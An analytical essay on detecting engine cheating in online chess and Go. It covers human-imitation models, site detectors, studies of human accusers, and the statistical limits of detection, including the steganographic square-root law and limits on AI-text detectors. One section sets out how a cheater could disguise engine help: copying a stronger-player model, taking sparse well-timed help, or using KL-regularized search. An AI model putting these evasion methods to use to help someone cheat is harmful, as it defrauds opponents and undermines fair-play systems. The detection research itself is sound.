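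L(r) = Σ log p_r(move).

The totals are turned into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This assumes every rating was equally likely beforehand.

In the earlier example, players rated 1500 choose move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C, the engine's move, 10%. Players rated 2400 might instead choose A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. If a player faces twenty such positions and chooses A eight times, B four times and C eight times, the natural logs of the probabilities of those choices add up to −27.3 for 1500 players and −21.6 for 2400 players. The difference of 5.7 means that a 2400 player is about 300 times as likely as a 1500 player to make these choices. Unlike a count of engine matches, this calculation also uses the choices between A and B. It cannot show whether a player registered at 1500 had help or has simply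 become much better.

Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, tested how well this kind of scoring estimates players' strength. They used KataGo's human-trained network at ten rank settings for Go and the nine original Maia networks for chess. For each setting or network, they computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of a player's moves.

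They combined these numbers with two other measures. One was the average engine loss, or how much worse the player's moves were than an engine's. The other was a strength score from Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, who trained a network to give higher scores to moves by stronger players. A further program learned to turn all the measures into one of eleven Go ranks or eight chess rating bands, each 200 points wide. With 20 games to judge from, it chose the right group this often:

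| Measures used | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.7% | 86.2% |
| Without the strength score | 87.7% | 78.5% |
| Without the imitation models | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Without engine losses | 91.9% | 85.0% |

Engine losses added almost nothing once the program had the two measures learned from human games. The researchers suspect that losses vary too much from game to game to be reliable. The result supports the idea that which moves people play is more informative than how good the moves are. However, the researchers used simple averages and medians of the losses, and Regan's model does far more with the same information.

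Models of weaker players were the most useful for telling strong players apart. The 5-dan and 7-dan settings gave nearly the same probability to moves by 8-dan and 9-dan players. The 2-kyu and 1-dan settings gave clearly lower probabilities to the 9-dan players' moves than to the 8-dan players' moves, because ordinary players would never think of them. Something similar may apply to engine help, where a move's unfamiliarity to players well below the top could be a better sign than its resemblance to a grandmaster's move.

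The accuracies in the table come from sets of games by many different players of the same rank, whose individual quirks average out, but a detector has to judge one person. When Kuboki and colleagues took all 15 games from a single player, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 63.2% in Go and from 78.1% to 60.4% in chess. Most of the errors were small, with the estimate within one group of the right answer more than 96% of the time. A player rated 1610 is placed in the wrong group if the estimate is just 11 points too low. The method should therefore detect someone rated 1200 who suddenly plays like a 2400, though none of these tests included cheats. An apparent gain of 200 points over 15 games is weak evidence of engine help.

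### Training a program on known cheats

In *Detecting Fair Play Violations in Chess Using Neural Networks* (2024), Iavich and Kevanishvili trained a network to label games directly as fair or assisted. Its inputs are the average loss per move according to several engines, the player's rating, the time spent on each move, and a measure based on Maia of how far the moves depart from ordinary human play and from the player's own style. They collected 25,000 games by grandmasters, known cheats and others. The network correctly classified 98% of the games in its validation set.

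That figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers left out what they call centaur games, in which a person plays some moves and takes others from an engine. Telling an engine's games from a person's is easier, since the engine is so much stronger. The paper also doesn't give a separate false positive rate. If the network wrongly flagged 2% of honest players and caught 98% of cheaters, then on a site where 1 in 100 players cheat, only about a third of the players it flagged would be guilty.

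The paper also reports only one score for all the inputs together, so how much the Maia measure contributes is unclear. The code printed in the paper does not match the text, which describes a network with convolutional and recurrent layers and 150 rounds of training. The code has a few simple layers and 10 rounds.

An earlier attempt without Maia did far worse on harder data. Oxera describes a 2021 study by Patria and colleagues that trained networks on 5,000 Lichess games by cheats and honest players. On games outside the training data, the networks were right only 52 to 57% of the time. The labels were poor because the researchers had to assume that anyone the site had banned was cheating on every move. Most data about cheating has this weakness, because a ban shows that a site believed a player had cheated, but not in which positions.

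In slides titled *Detecting fair play violations in chess using Neural networks*, Kevanishvili describes plans to add personal Maia models. The program would then measure whether someone plays like an engine, like a human and like themselves.

### Comparing players with their own past

A personal baseline allows for ideas that a particular player has studied. It could also expose an account whose moves stop resembling its owner's, whether an engine or a stronger friend is choosing them.

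Chess players are recognizable enough from their moves that comparing an account's games could plausibly reveal engine help. In earlier work, McIlroy-Young and Wang's group identified players from a pool of 400 with 98% accuracy, using a separate model for each player. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, which they first presented in 2021, replaced those models with one network that turns a set of games into a list of numbers describing the player's style. Two sets by the same person should produce similar lists, so a site could compare the lists from an account's old and new games without training a new model for each player.

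However, picking the best match from a list of candidates is easier than deciding whether one particular person played the games. If 2% of honest accounts looked as if they had changed hands, a site that checked 100,000 of them would wrongly suspect 2,000 people. Honest players also change how they play when they get a coach, come back after a break or learn new openings, and openings had a large effect on the 400-player results. The comparison would work best on someone who first uses an engine after years of honest play, because it needs honest games to compare with, and someone who has cheated since opening the account has none.

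The identification experiments also distinguished people from one another, which is a different task from distinguishing one person's unaided play from their play with help. The experiments do not show how many engine moves it takes before a player's games stop looking like their own.

### Judging Go games by their effect on the score

Strong engines arrived much later in Go than in chess, and research on cheating followed them. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, define the effect of a move as how much it changes the engine's estimate of the final score. They prefer this to the change in the chance of winning, which depends too much on the stage of the game. A move that loses one point might lower the chance of winning by 5 percentage points early on and by 50 near the end.

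The researchers applied the measure to four online games, which a professional player also examined. In one game they judged honest, two strong players each lost about 0.65 points per move. In another, both players lost only 0.20 to 0.25 points per move, although the position offered many chances to go wrong. The researchers doubt that even the world champion could play so well and think both players were using an engine.

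A different sign appeared in the remaining two games. In one, White made almost no mistakes against a professional for 86 moves, until White's chance of winning reached 98%. White's moves then became sloppy, but the win was never in danger. Many Go engines play like this because they choose moves that maximize the chance of winning, regardless of the margin. People who are ahead also play safe, but they seldom switch so abruptly from near-perfect moves to careless ones.

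Nobody confirmed that the suspected players in these games had cheated. The researchers also used their tools in a real online tournament, where they caught a player who then admitted to cheating. They still think fully automatic detection may never be possible in Go because of false positives.

A move's effect measures its quality. The human baseline in this work came from the professional, who judged that few people would consider some of the moves. KataGo's human-trained network, released four years later, could quantify that judgement for each rank. In the *KataGo v1.15.x* discussion, its developer wrote that tiny statistical differences in style would hardly expose a careful cheat who uses an engine only to check who is ahead and avoid the occasional blunder. As the developer understood it, chess sites also look at thinking times, mouse movements and switches between windows for this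 reason.

### How well people spot cheats

David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, tested whether players can tell when an opponent is getting help. He and Jordan von Hippel ran an online tournament in which eight players met each other twice, for 56 games in all. Before each round, they secretly told some players that they would be cheats, then sent them engine suggestions at critical moments, which the players could ignore.

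After the tournament, every player could accuse their opponents of cheating. Von Hippel explains in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* that players gained a point for each correct accusation and lost a point for each false one. A cheat who was correctly accused lost a point and a half. Prize money depended on the total, so players had good reason to cheat discreetly and accuse carefully.

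Players were right in 69% of their accusations, according to PedroPinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, in which Smerdon puts chance at 50%. The number of blunders the accuser had made was the best predictor of an accusation, while the number of engine moves the opponent had used made no difference. Smerdon suspects people find it easier to blame a cheat than their own bad play.

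The cheats also played worse than usual on the moves they chose themselves, apparently because they felt distracted and guilty. An estimate of how much a few engine moves help may therefore be too high if it assumes the player's other moves are as good as usual. Smerdon acknowledges that practised cheats might learn to avoid this drop in quality.

For a larger test, the researchers turned the tournament games into a survey. Each participant saw seven games and decided whether a given player in each had cheated. They could see approximate ratings, the engine's evaluation after every move and how long each move had taken. Among more than 4,000 people with verified ratings, the average success rate was about 54%. Those with over ten years of experience averaged 58%, and Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven right. By the time von Hippel wrote about the survey,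 more than 10,000 people had taken part and 45 had perfect scores. Random guessing by 10,000 people would produce about 78.

The 69% is the share of accused players who were guilty, so it is comparable to the last column of the table of flags above. It is that high only because cheating was so common in the experiment. If half the opponents were cheating, as Smerdon's 50% suggests, an accusation raised the odds of guilt by a factor of about 2.2. On a site where 1 in 100 players cheat, an equally reliable accusation would be right about 2% of the time. A z-score of 3.54 could raise the odds by a factor of up to 5,000. But the statistical test needs many more moves, and it might miss a cheat who takes a few suggestions in a single game, which is the kind of cheating Smerdon's players were looking for.

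### What the chess sites disclose

No chess or Go platform is publicly known to use an imitation model to detect cheating. The two largest chess sites differ greatly in how much detail they give about their methods, but neither mentions such a model.

Lichess publishes its code, and its *irwin* describes a program that has Stockfish analyse a player's games and then uses a neural network to assess the results. The program can mark cheats and helps human moderators judge suspicious players. It retrains about once a day on players it has already analysed, to keep up with changing habits. If the labels come from the site's own past verdicts, the network may learn to repeat old mistakes.

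A second program, Kaladin, applies convolutional networks, which first became popular for recognizing images, to the summary statistics that Lichess calls insights. A forum user in *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?* says that Irwin looks for play typical of engines and Kaladin for play untypical of the player. If that is right, Kaladin has some kind of personal baseline, built from statistics about past games rather than from a model that predicts the player's moves.

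Chess.com keeps its methods secret so that cheats cannot learn to avoid them, but says it looks at more than 100 factors and simulates the limits of human play. The World Economic Forum quotes the site as saying that the core of its detection system is a statistical model of how likely a human is to match an engine's top moves. This human baseline serves much the same purpose as Regan's. It could come from an imitation model, but nothing the company has published indicates that it does.

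From January to March 2025, Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules, roughly 85% of them without human review. It closed around 105,000 more in October 2025, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2025). The site received about 28,000 appeals in the first quarter and granted about 56 of them (0.2%). It cites this as evidence that mistakes are rare, but most people whose accounts it closed never appealed, and it decided the appeals itself, so the true rate of false positives could be much higher.

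Chess.com no longer relies on the moves alone for its most important games. Since September 2025, it has required everyone who plays in a prize event to run its monitoring software, usually with two cameras, and staff may ask a player to get up and show them the room.

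## Using human-like play to disguise engine help

A cheat who copies a superhuman engine on every move is fairly easy to catch. Cheats can make detection harder in three broad ways: copying an imitation model set above their own level, taking engine help on only a few moves, and choosing strong moves that a person could plausibly find. Each method weakens a different part of the evidence in the moves.

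### Copying a model of stronger players

The 1100 player in the earlier example, who copies a model of 1500 players, makes a 1500 player's mistakes. The moves match an engine's no more often than a real 1500 player's would, so a program that looks for computer-like play finds little. But the moves are still too good for an 1100 player, and a test based on the registered rating, such as Regan's, can detect this until the rating rises to match. After that, the main signs left are the rapid rise in rating and any change in style from the account's earlier games.

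A model's errors in imitating people can also expose a player who copies its moves, for example when time is short. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* compared two versions of a model, only one of which received the clock times as input. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time. The version without the clock blundered 9.5% of the time, probably because it had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play. Anyone copying it would blunder suspiciously rarely when short of time. The version with the clock blundered 11.4% of the time, so this sign may not last.

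No case of someone cheating with Maia or a similar model is public. The players who confess in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* name only ordinary engines such as Stockfish and Hiarcs. One grandmaster admits to using a computer from about move 17 until the end of a game. Kassa Korley, a director at Chess.com, told Klein in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that the site follows the latest tools for evading detection and is confident it can spot "inhuman play". Korley was answering a question about chatbots, and he did not say whether the site can spot a machine whose play looks human.

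The lack of reported cases doesn't tell us much, because a disguise that worked would go undetected. *Can cheating be helpful, and the solution to cheat detection*, a post on Lichess, suggests giving people a place to cheat openly and training a neural network on their games. That would at least supply examples of cheating that no detector had selected, though people who cheat with permission may not behave like people trying to get away with it.

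### Help on one or two moves

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, measured how much a player gains from occasional engine help. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other. A third copy, set to 3190, analyzed the game and could choose a limited number of White's moves.

Under the best policy, the helper estimated how much its move would improve White's final result and stepped in only if it expected to gain no more by waiting for a later opportunity. Each score below is an average over a million games.

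| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, chosen at random | 0.512 |
| Five moves, chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

By the Elo formula, one well-timed move was worth about 140 rating points and two were worth about 255. With one randomly timed move, White scored slightly lower than with no help. The difference is larger than chance should produce over so many games, and the paper does not explain it. Timing clearly matters far more than the number of moves, since one well-timed move helped White more than five randomly timed ones.

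When help is this sparse, counting engine matches in a single game is nearly useless. If an honest player matches the engine on half of 40 moves, the count has a standard deviation of about three, so one extra match does not stand out. But the player's results still improve, and the borrowed moves come in positions where the player would otherwise have made a serious mistake. A detector that predicts which moves people at that level tend to miss could look for a player who keeps finding them in such positions.

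Keren did not run any detector. Keren assumed that limiting help to a few moves would hide it, and measured only the benefit of the help. The players were weakened engines, which make different mistakes from people.

Engines are also better than people at turning an advantage into a win. Keren compared the engine games with Lichess games between players rated about 1500. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, White averaged 0.81 in the engine games and 0.64 in the human games. The average gap across positions was about 0.08, so Keren lowers the estimate for one well-timed move to 0.63, a gain of about 85 rating points. Even that could be too high, because a well-timed move tends to create a large advantage, where the gap between engines and people was widest, and because the cheats in Smerdon's tournament played worse than usual on their own moves.

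The helper in this experiment also examined every position to decide when to step in. A person who played only one engine move might therefore have been in contact with the engine for the whole game. The moves would show almost no sign of that contact, but other evidence might.

### Strong moves that a person might find

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted to build programs that play well and still make sense to people. Their method starts from an imitation model and searches for better moves, but charges a price for departing from the model. In simplified form, the program tries to maximize

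expected result − λ × (divergence from the human model).

The divergence is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence each choice gives, on average, for telling two sets of probabilities apart. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. If λ is very large, the program just imitates people, and if it is close to zero, the program plays like an ordinary engine.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search to Maia made it worse at predicting people's moves. Jacob and colleagues later found that search improved prediction if its move choices stayed close enough to the human model's. Their best versions raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for the Maia network trained on players rated about 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for a network trained on professional Go games. Some versions won more than 90% of their games against the network they started from and still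 predicted human moves better than it did.

This does not show that a program can play at superhuman strength and look human. The researchers judged that the 1900 network played hundreds of points below the people it had learned from, so much of the improvement may only have brought it back to their level. When the search had the most freedom they tested, accuracy fell to 52.4%, below that of the network alone. Search helped even less in predicting the moves of players rated 1100. It raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the freest version lowered it from 51.1% to 47.4%. Weak players apparently differ from a calculating program in ways that are harder to hide. The researchers did not test any of these versions against people or a cheat detector.

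A program like this one makes individual moves look less strange to a detector, because it avoids the brilliant retreat that nobody at the player's level would consider. But to gain anything, it still has to choose good moves more often than the player would. Suppose it changes the earlier split of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C to 40%, 30% and 30%, where C is the engine's move. A 1500 player finds C often enough that no single choice of it looks odd. Over twenty such positions, though, the disguised player picks C about six times, while an honest player would pick it six or more times in only about one of every 89 sets of twenty. That evidence is far too weak to convict anyone, but it gets stronger as the program is used in more games.

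### The argument over KataGo's human network

When KataGo's developer released the human-trained network in 2024, some players on the Online Go Server's forum thought it would mainly benefit cheaters. One critic in *KataGo v1.15.x* wrote that people had identified cheaters by comparing players' moves with an AI's, and that this would become very hard now that an AI could play like a human.

The developer replied that human-like bots had existed since about 2013. They played at low to middle amateur dan level without search, and some similar bots had reached 4 or 5 dan on public servers. The main change was that the new network worked inside the software players already used to analyse their games. The developer admitted that this convenience might matter to people who copy nearly every move, but not to careful cheats, who were already very hard to catch from their moves.

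Comparing a player's moves with a superhuman engine's fails to detect a good imitation of human play. Many of a 5 dan player's moves differ from the engine's, so a person copying a 5 dan model will not match the engine unusually often. But investigators have as much access to the model as cheats do, and can use it to spot someone registered at 5 kyu who plays like a 5 dan.

Comparisons with engines were already causing disputes. Javaness2, RobertJasiek and colleagues, in *On handling online cheating with AI*, discuss a case from about 2018 in which a European online league convicted a player because 98% of the moves in one game were among the top three choices of Leela, a Go program of the time. The player won on appeal. One contributor calculated the same figure for other strong players and got 54% to 88%. The 98% was higher, but people had investigated that game because it looked suspicious,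 and the same player's figures in two other games were 86% and 78%.

The developer's point about 2013 shows that this disguise was not new. The release could still have made a difference, because the older bots could not help someone who wanted to pass as a 9 dan. The developer offered no measurements to support the opinion about subtle help. Keren's results make that opinion plausible, since a single move can bring a large benefit, but nobody in the discussion tested how many games a detector would need.

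The critic also replied that an adjustable model could play just a little better than the opponent, and that checks on the player's computer would not help if the program ran somewhere else. This shifted the argument from the moves to the other evidence that sites collect.

### Thinking time, computer activity and rating gains

Thinking time can expose a cheat because consulting an engine causes delays that have little to do with how hard the position is. *The Dark Side of Online Chess*, a player's blog post, describes a game against an account that moved every ten seconds and had gained 800 points in about ten days. People usually recapture a piece at once and take longer over a difficult choice, so such an even pace looks odd.

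Imitation models can now time their moves more naturally. Allie's timing was already fairly close to human, apart from long pauses over obvious moves. The clock-aware model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* predicts a separate range of times for each possible move, so it can give a forced recapture less time than a risky sacrifice. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The model predicted 1.3 seconds, while the version without the clock predicted 3.1, which the researchers call a conspicuous sign of a machine. Across all positions, adding the clock cut the median timing error from 1.9 seconds to 0.9.

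These results come from recorded games, and the researchers have not tested whether the model's timing would convince an opponent. The training data comes from Lichess, which publishes clock times only to the nearest second. A model trained on these times cannot learn how people's times vary within a second, which matters a lot when the average move takes 1.2 seconds. A site that privately keeps more precise times would have a baseline that outsiders could not easily copy, which may help it detect engine use.

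Playing human-like moves does not hide mouse movements or switches between windows, because these do not depend on which moves are played. Chess.com says that it considers behavioural factors and account data as well as the level of play, but it does not list them. Mouse and window data cover only the computer on which the person is playing, so they can miss help from elsewhere, such as the experimental smart glasses in IBTimes UK's *'Ruined Chess for Everyone'* (2026).

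A sudden rise in results is harder to avoid, because a cheat gains little without scoring better. But honest players also improve, sometimes quickly, and a rise of 85 rating points, which Keren estimates is the gain from help with one well-timed move per game, would not seem unusual. A rating gain is therefore a reason to look more closely at an account, but poor grounds for closing it.

### Supervised play and identity checks

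Supervision is meant to keep engine help from reaching the player. At the Paris leg of the 2025 Freestyle Chess Grand Slam, an in-person event, players went through airport-style metal scanners and could not bring in electronic devices, according to Firstpost (2025). Fair-play officers then monitored the players. Chess.com's cameras for prize events provide weaker supervision because the player still chooses the room.

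Supervised games also give people who build detectors a more reliable baseline than ordinary online games, because the moves are more likely to be the player's own. An investigator could compare a player's supervised and unsupervised results, although nerves and different time limits would account for some of the difference.

Identity checks address a different problem, which is knowing who is playing. A site can compare players with their own past, including by looking for sudden rating gains, only if it knows which past is theirs. Someone who opens a new account leaves that history behind, and an account's owner can let a stronger friend play.

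Timur Turlov, then president of the Kazakhstan Chess Federation, proposed using facial recognition against cheating during the 2026 campaign for the FIDE presidency. World Chess' *Turlov Wants Facial Recognition And AI In FIDE War On Chess Cheating* quotes him as saying that cheap biometric identification could ensure "a single person will have a single account" in competitive chess. For professionals, whose photographs FIDE already has, he said the system could confirm that the right person was playing. It could at least stop other players from running several accounts. He also wanted FIDE to invest in a powerful AI system for catching cheats, perhaps with technology companies and chess platforms.

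ChessBase's *Timur Turlov elected President of FIDE* (2026) reported that Turlov won the election on September 26, so he can now pursue the idea. He accepted that no system would end cheating. Facial recognition would make it harder to escape a ban or a suspicious record, but it would not show whether a correctly identified player was running an engine. World Chess also points to unanswered questions about privacy, who would store the data, and how the system would work across FIDE's member federations.

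### Secret detectors and the people they accuse

Chess.com has good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because a cheater with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a disguise until it passed. An older page on the site, *Fair Play And Cheat-Detection*, also cites unspecified legal considerations.

Honest players suffer when Chess.com wrongly accuses them of cheating. The site says it chose its false-positive rate deliberately, because a stricter standard of evidence would let tens of thousands of cheats continue, but it does not publish the rate. Its rules let it close an account and publicly label it a fair-play violation merely because it suspects cheating. The owner can appeal but cannot examine the evidence.

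Chess.com has let some outsiders see more of its detection system. It says that Natesh Pillai, a Harvard statistician, checked its algorithms in 2016, and that the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020 after a review by statistical experts. Dozens of strong players have also toured it, and those whose praise the site publishes signed non-disclosure agreements. Both expert reviews took place before Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 existed, so they don't show how well the system handles the best current imitations of human play.

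Publishing a detector's code does not make it accountable. In *Anti-cheating*, scchess (2021) complained that the code for Lichess's detector, Irwin, was useless to outsiders in practice because nothing explained its inputs, its data format or exactly what it predicted. An accused player could read the code but not check its verdict.

Uncertainty about detectors can change how honest people play. A Go player in the discussion with Javaness2 and colleagues had no way of knowing how good a site's automatic detection system was so, for fear of being flagged, the player regularly chose openings that bots avoid.

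In July 2026, Williams (2026) reported in *Chess federation suspends Kramnik for public cheating allegations against Daniel Naroditsky* that FIDE had suspended Vladimir Kramnik for at least a year for repeatedly making unsubstantiated public allegations against several players. Kramnik was the champion whom Topalov's team had accused in 2006. A site that closes an account may have much better evidence than Kramnik did, but if it keeps that evidence secret, the accused player and the public cannot check it.

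A site could give up some secrecy at little risk by publishing how often its system flags supervised games, where cheating is unlikely, and by letting an independent panel examine the evidence in disputed cases. Cheats would not learn from either step which signals to avoid.

Outside review also becomes more important as imitation improves. Regan could check the 2006 accusation against Kramnik because the moves were public and anyone could run the engine. Mouse and window records belong to the site, and nobody else can check them. If human-like moves make the public evidence less useful, more verdicts will depend on those records.

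## How much hidden help statistics can find

The number of moves a detector needs to find disguised engine help depends on how far the player's choices depart from unaided play. Probability theory sets a minimum for that number, and so also limits how much a player can gain from any disguise.

### The best possible test

Let p be the probabilities of an unaided person's choices, the human baseline, and q the probabilities for someone with help. For each move, a detector can divide the probability under q by the probability under p. A ratio above 1 favours help. The detector then adds up the logarithms of the ratios, as it would with log-probabilities:

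S = Σ log(q(move) / p(move)).

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test catches more cheats than the likelihood-ratio test at the same rate of false positives. If it can't reliably detect cheating, no other analysis of the same moves can.

Take the 1500 player who chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose a helper forces C, the engine's move, in a share e of such positions and leaves the player alone in the rest. With e = 10%, the split becomes 54%, 27% and 19%. Each C then adds log 1.9, or 0.642, to the score, and each A or B subtracts 0.105. The helped player's score grows on average by

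0.19 × 0.642 − 0.81 × 0.105 ≈ 0.037

per choice. This average is the KL divergence between q and p, in units called nats because the logarithms are natural. Evidence of 5,000 to 1 requires a score of log 5,000, about 8.5, which takes about 230 choices.

| Share of positions with help | How often the player chooses C | Evidence per choice (nats) | Choices for 5,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.128 | 67 |
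| 10% | 19% | 0.037 | 230 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.010 | 850 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.0004 | 19,400 |

These totals include only choices in positions like this one. If a game contains ten of them, 230 choices take 23 games and 850 take 85. Because of luck, only about half of the players with 10% help will have reached odds of 5,000 to 1 after 230 choices. Catching nine in ten of these players takes about 450 choices.

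Detection also requires guessing e, the share of positions in which someone takes help. A test designed for 10% help would need about 2,850 choices instead of 850 to catch someone who takes help in 5% of positions. Averaging the ratio over several guesses of e avoids most of this increase.

A site can use this test to check players after every game without eventually flagging everyone. Saha and Ramdas (2024) explain why in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*. The product of the ratios behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds that the player is getting help. An honest player's moves give the gambler no advantage, so the chance of the wealth ever reaching 5,000 is at most 1 in 5,000, however long the betting goes on. The probability that a flagged player cheated still depends on how common cheating is.

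### Why half the help takes nearly four times the data

Halving the help halves the number of extra Cs. It also makes each C weaker evidence, because a player with less help would choose C less often. The amount a C adds to the score falls from 0.64 to 0.37. Both effects together make the divergence shrink roughly with the square of the help. In this example, for small e,

KL ≈ 4.5 × e².

The approximation gives 0.045 at 10% and 0.011 at 5%. Both are slightly above the exact values, which is why the data needed rises 3.7 times rather than four.

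To keep the total evidence below a fixed limit, a cheat therefore has to take help less often as they play more games. With a limit of 5,000 to 1, a cheat can take help about 23 times in 230 choices, 42 times in 850 and 190 times in 19,400. When the number of choices quadruples, the amount of help they can take only about doubles.

People who study steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking objects such as photographs, call this the square-root law. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves a simple version for a picture made of n random bits. A detector can become arbitrarily accurate if the hidden message grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes nearly useless if it grows more slowly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested four real detection methods on messages and pictures of various sizes, and the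 results closely followed the law.

A similar law governs radio transmissions hidden in background noise. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley's *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) derives it from the same two facts: divergence adds up over observations, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) extends the law to a broad class of channels that carry separate symbols, which are more like chess moves than a continuous signal is.

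The law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt" because some models of steganography allow the hidden message to grow in proportion to n. Ker explains that someone who knows exactly how innocent objects vary can match that variation and be undetectable. In chess, a spy with a perfect model of players rated 1500 could pass messages this way, by letting different ordinary moves stand for different symbols. But a cheat who imitated those players perfectly would play no better than they do.

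The law also applies only when the help is small compared with how often people make the same choice unaided. If only one in a thousand players rated 1500 found C, help in 10% of positions would produce 5,000-to-1 evidence after about 23 choices, a tenth of the number above.

### The best trade between strength and resemblance

A helper who only ever forces C may be giving away more evidence than necessary. To find the best possible disguise, give each move a value v, the result a player can expect after playing it. The problem is then to get the highest average value for a given divergence from human play. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the solution for language models that developers train to earn high scores while staying close to an original model:

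q(move) ∝ p(move) × exp(b × v(move)).

The symbol ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1. A larger b favours strength over resemblance. Jacob and Wu's group used the same kind of trade-off in chess and Go, where their penalty λ corresponds to 1/b. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applies it to a program for the strategy game Diplomacy.

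Suppose the expected score is 0.50 after A, 0.30 after B, a common mistake, and 0.60 after C. Forcing C in 10% of positions raises the average from 0.45 to 0.465. The formula reaches the same average by choosing A 64% of the time, B 24% and C 12%, with most of the gain coming from choosing B less often. Its divergence is only 0.011 nats, so 5,000-to-1 evidence takes about 770 choices, compared with 230 when C is forced. No disguise with the same gain per choice can leave less evidence in these positions.

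Mroueh also shows that the average gain over the original model is at most

√(2σ² × KL),

where σ² describes how widely the values of its choices vary. So the gain per choice grows with the square root of the evidence per choice, which is the square-root law again, now for playing strength. If each game had ten positions like this one and the gains simply added up, the player would score 0.15 points more per game. Against equal opponents that is worth about 110 rating points, and it would take 77 games to reach 5,000 to 1. A cheat who wanted to last four times as long could keep only about half the gain per game.

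### The limit for text

The same reasoning produced a dispute over AI-text detectors in 2023. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on any detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random machine-written text than to a random human one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. In the chess example with 10% help, that set is just C, and TV is 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09. The theorem is

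AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. For a detector to catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, as an application such as plagiarism checking might require, the TV must be at least 0.89.

The theorem does not specify how large TV is for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as language models improve, and tested this in two small experiments. In one, larger networks came closer to the true distribution of artificial three-word texts. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, came closer to human web text, but the researchers had to sort all words and word pieces into five groups to make the comparison. Both experiments used models trained only to predict text, so the results reveal little about models also trained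 to be helpful assistants, whose writing may be less typical of people because of that training.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine more than one text from the same source. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. The theorem still holds, but it now applies to the total variation distance between the distributions of whole collections of texts. If the human and machine distributions differ at all, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, so enough samples make detection possible.

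Chakraborty and colleagues give the number of samples required as roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. It is safer to treat this as a sufficient number, since some cases need far fewer. When TV is 0.1, about 440 independent texts are always enough to bring the sum of the false-positive and miss rates down to 11%. But if a tenth of machine texts contained a phrase that no person ever wrote, TV would also be 0.1, and 21 texts would be enough to reach the same 11%.

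In the same paper's experiments, detectors' AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with length. In another test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, a second, equally informative text would raise AUROC only to about 0.81, so the paired classifier probably gained something else as well.

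The reply helps little when samples are scarce. A teacher with one suspicious essay cannot ask for 439 more, and the essay's sentences are not independent samples because they share a topic and an author.

### When the baseline is wrong

All the sample sizes above assume that p is exactly right for the person being tested. But an honest player rated 1500 who has studied the idea behind C might play it 19% of the time. This player's score would grow as fast as the score of a player with 10% help, and would also reach 5,000 to 1 after about 230 choices. More games would only strengthen the false accusation. The gambler's guarantee fails too, because the odds are no longer fair.

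Much smaller errors in the baseline can also raise an honest player's score. In the test designed for 10% help, the score rises on average for any honest player who chooses C more than 14.1% of the time. The threshold falls to 12.1% in a test designed for 5% help and 10.4% in one designed for 1% help. Finding subtler help therefore takes a more accurate baseline as well as more data, and nobody knows how accurate current models of human play are at this scale. Steganography has the same difficulty, and Ker calls statistical models of real images very inaccurate.

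A cautious detector can allow for some error, for example by treating anyone who chooses C up to 12% of the time as honest. It then needs about 420 choices to reach evidence of 5,000 to 1 against a player with 10% help, and about 3,000 against one with 5%. A player with 1% help chooses C only 10.9% of the time, so this detector will never have grounds to flag them.

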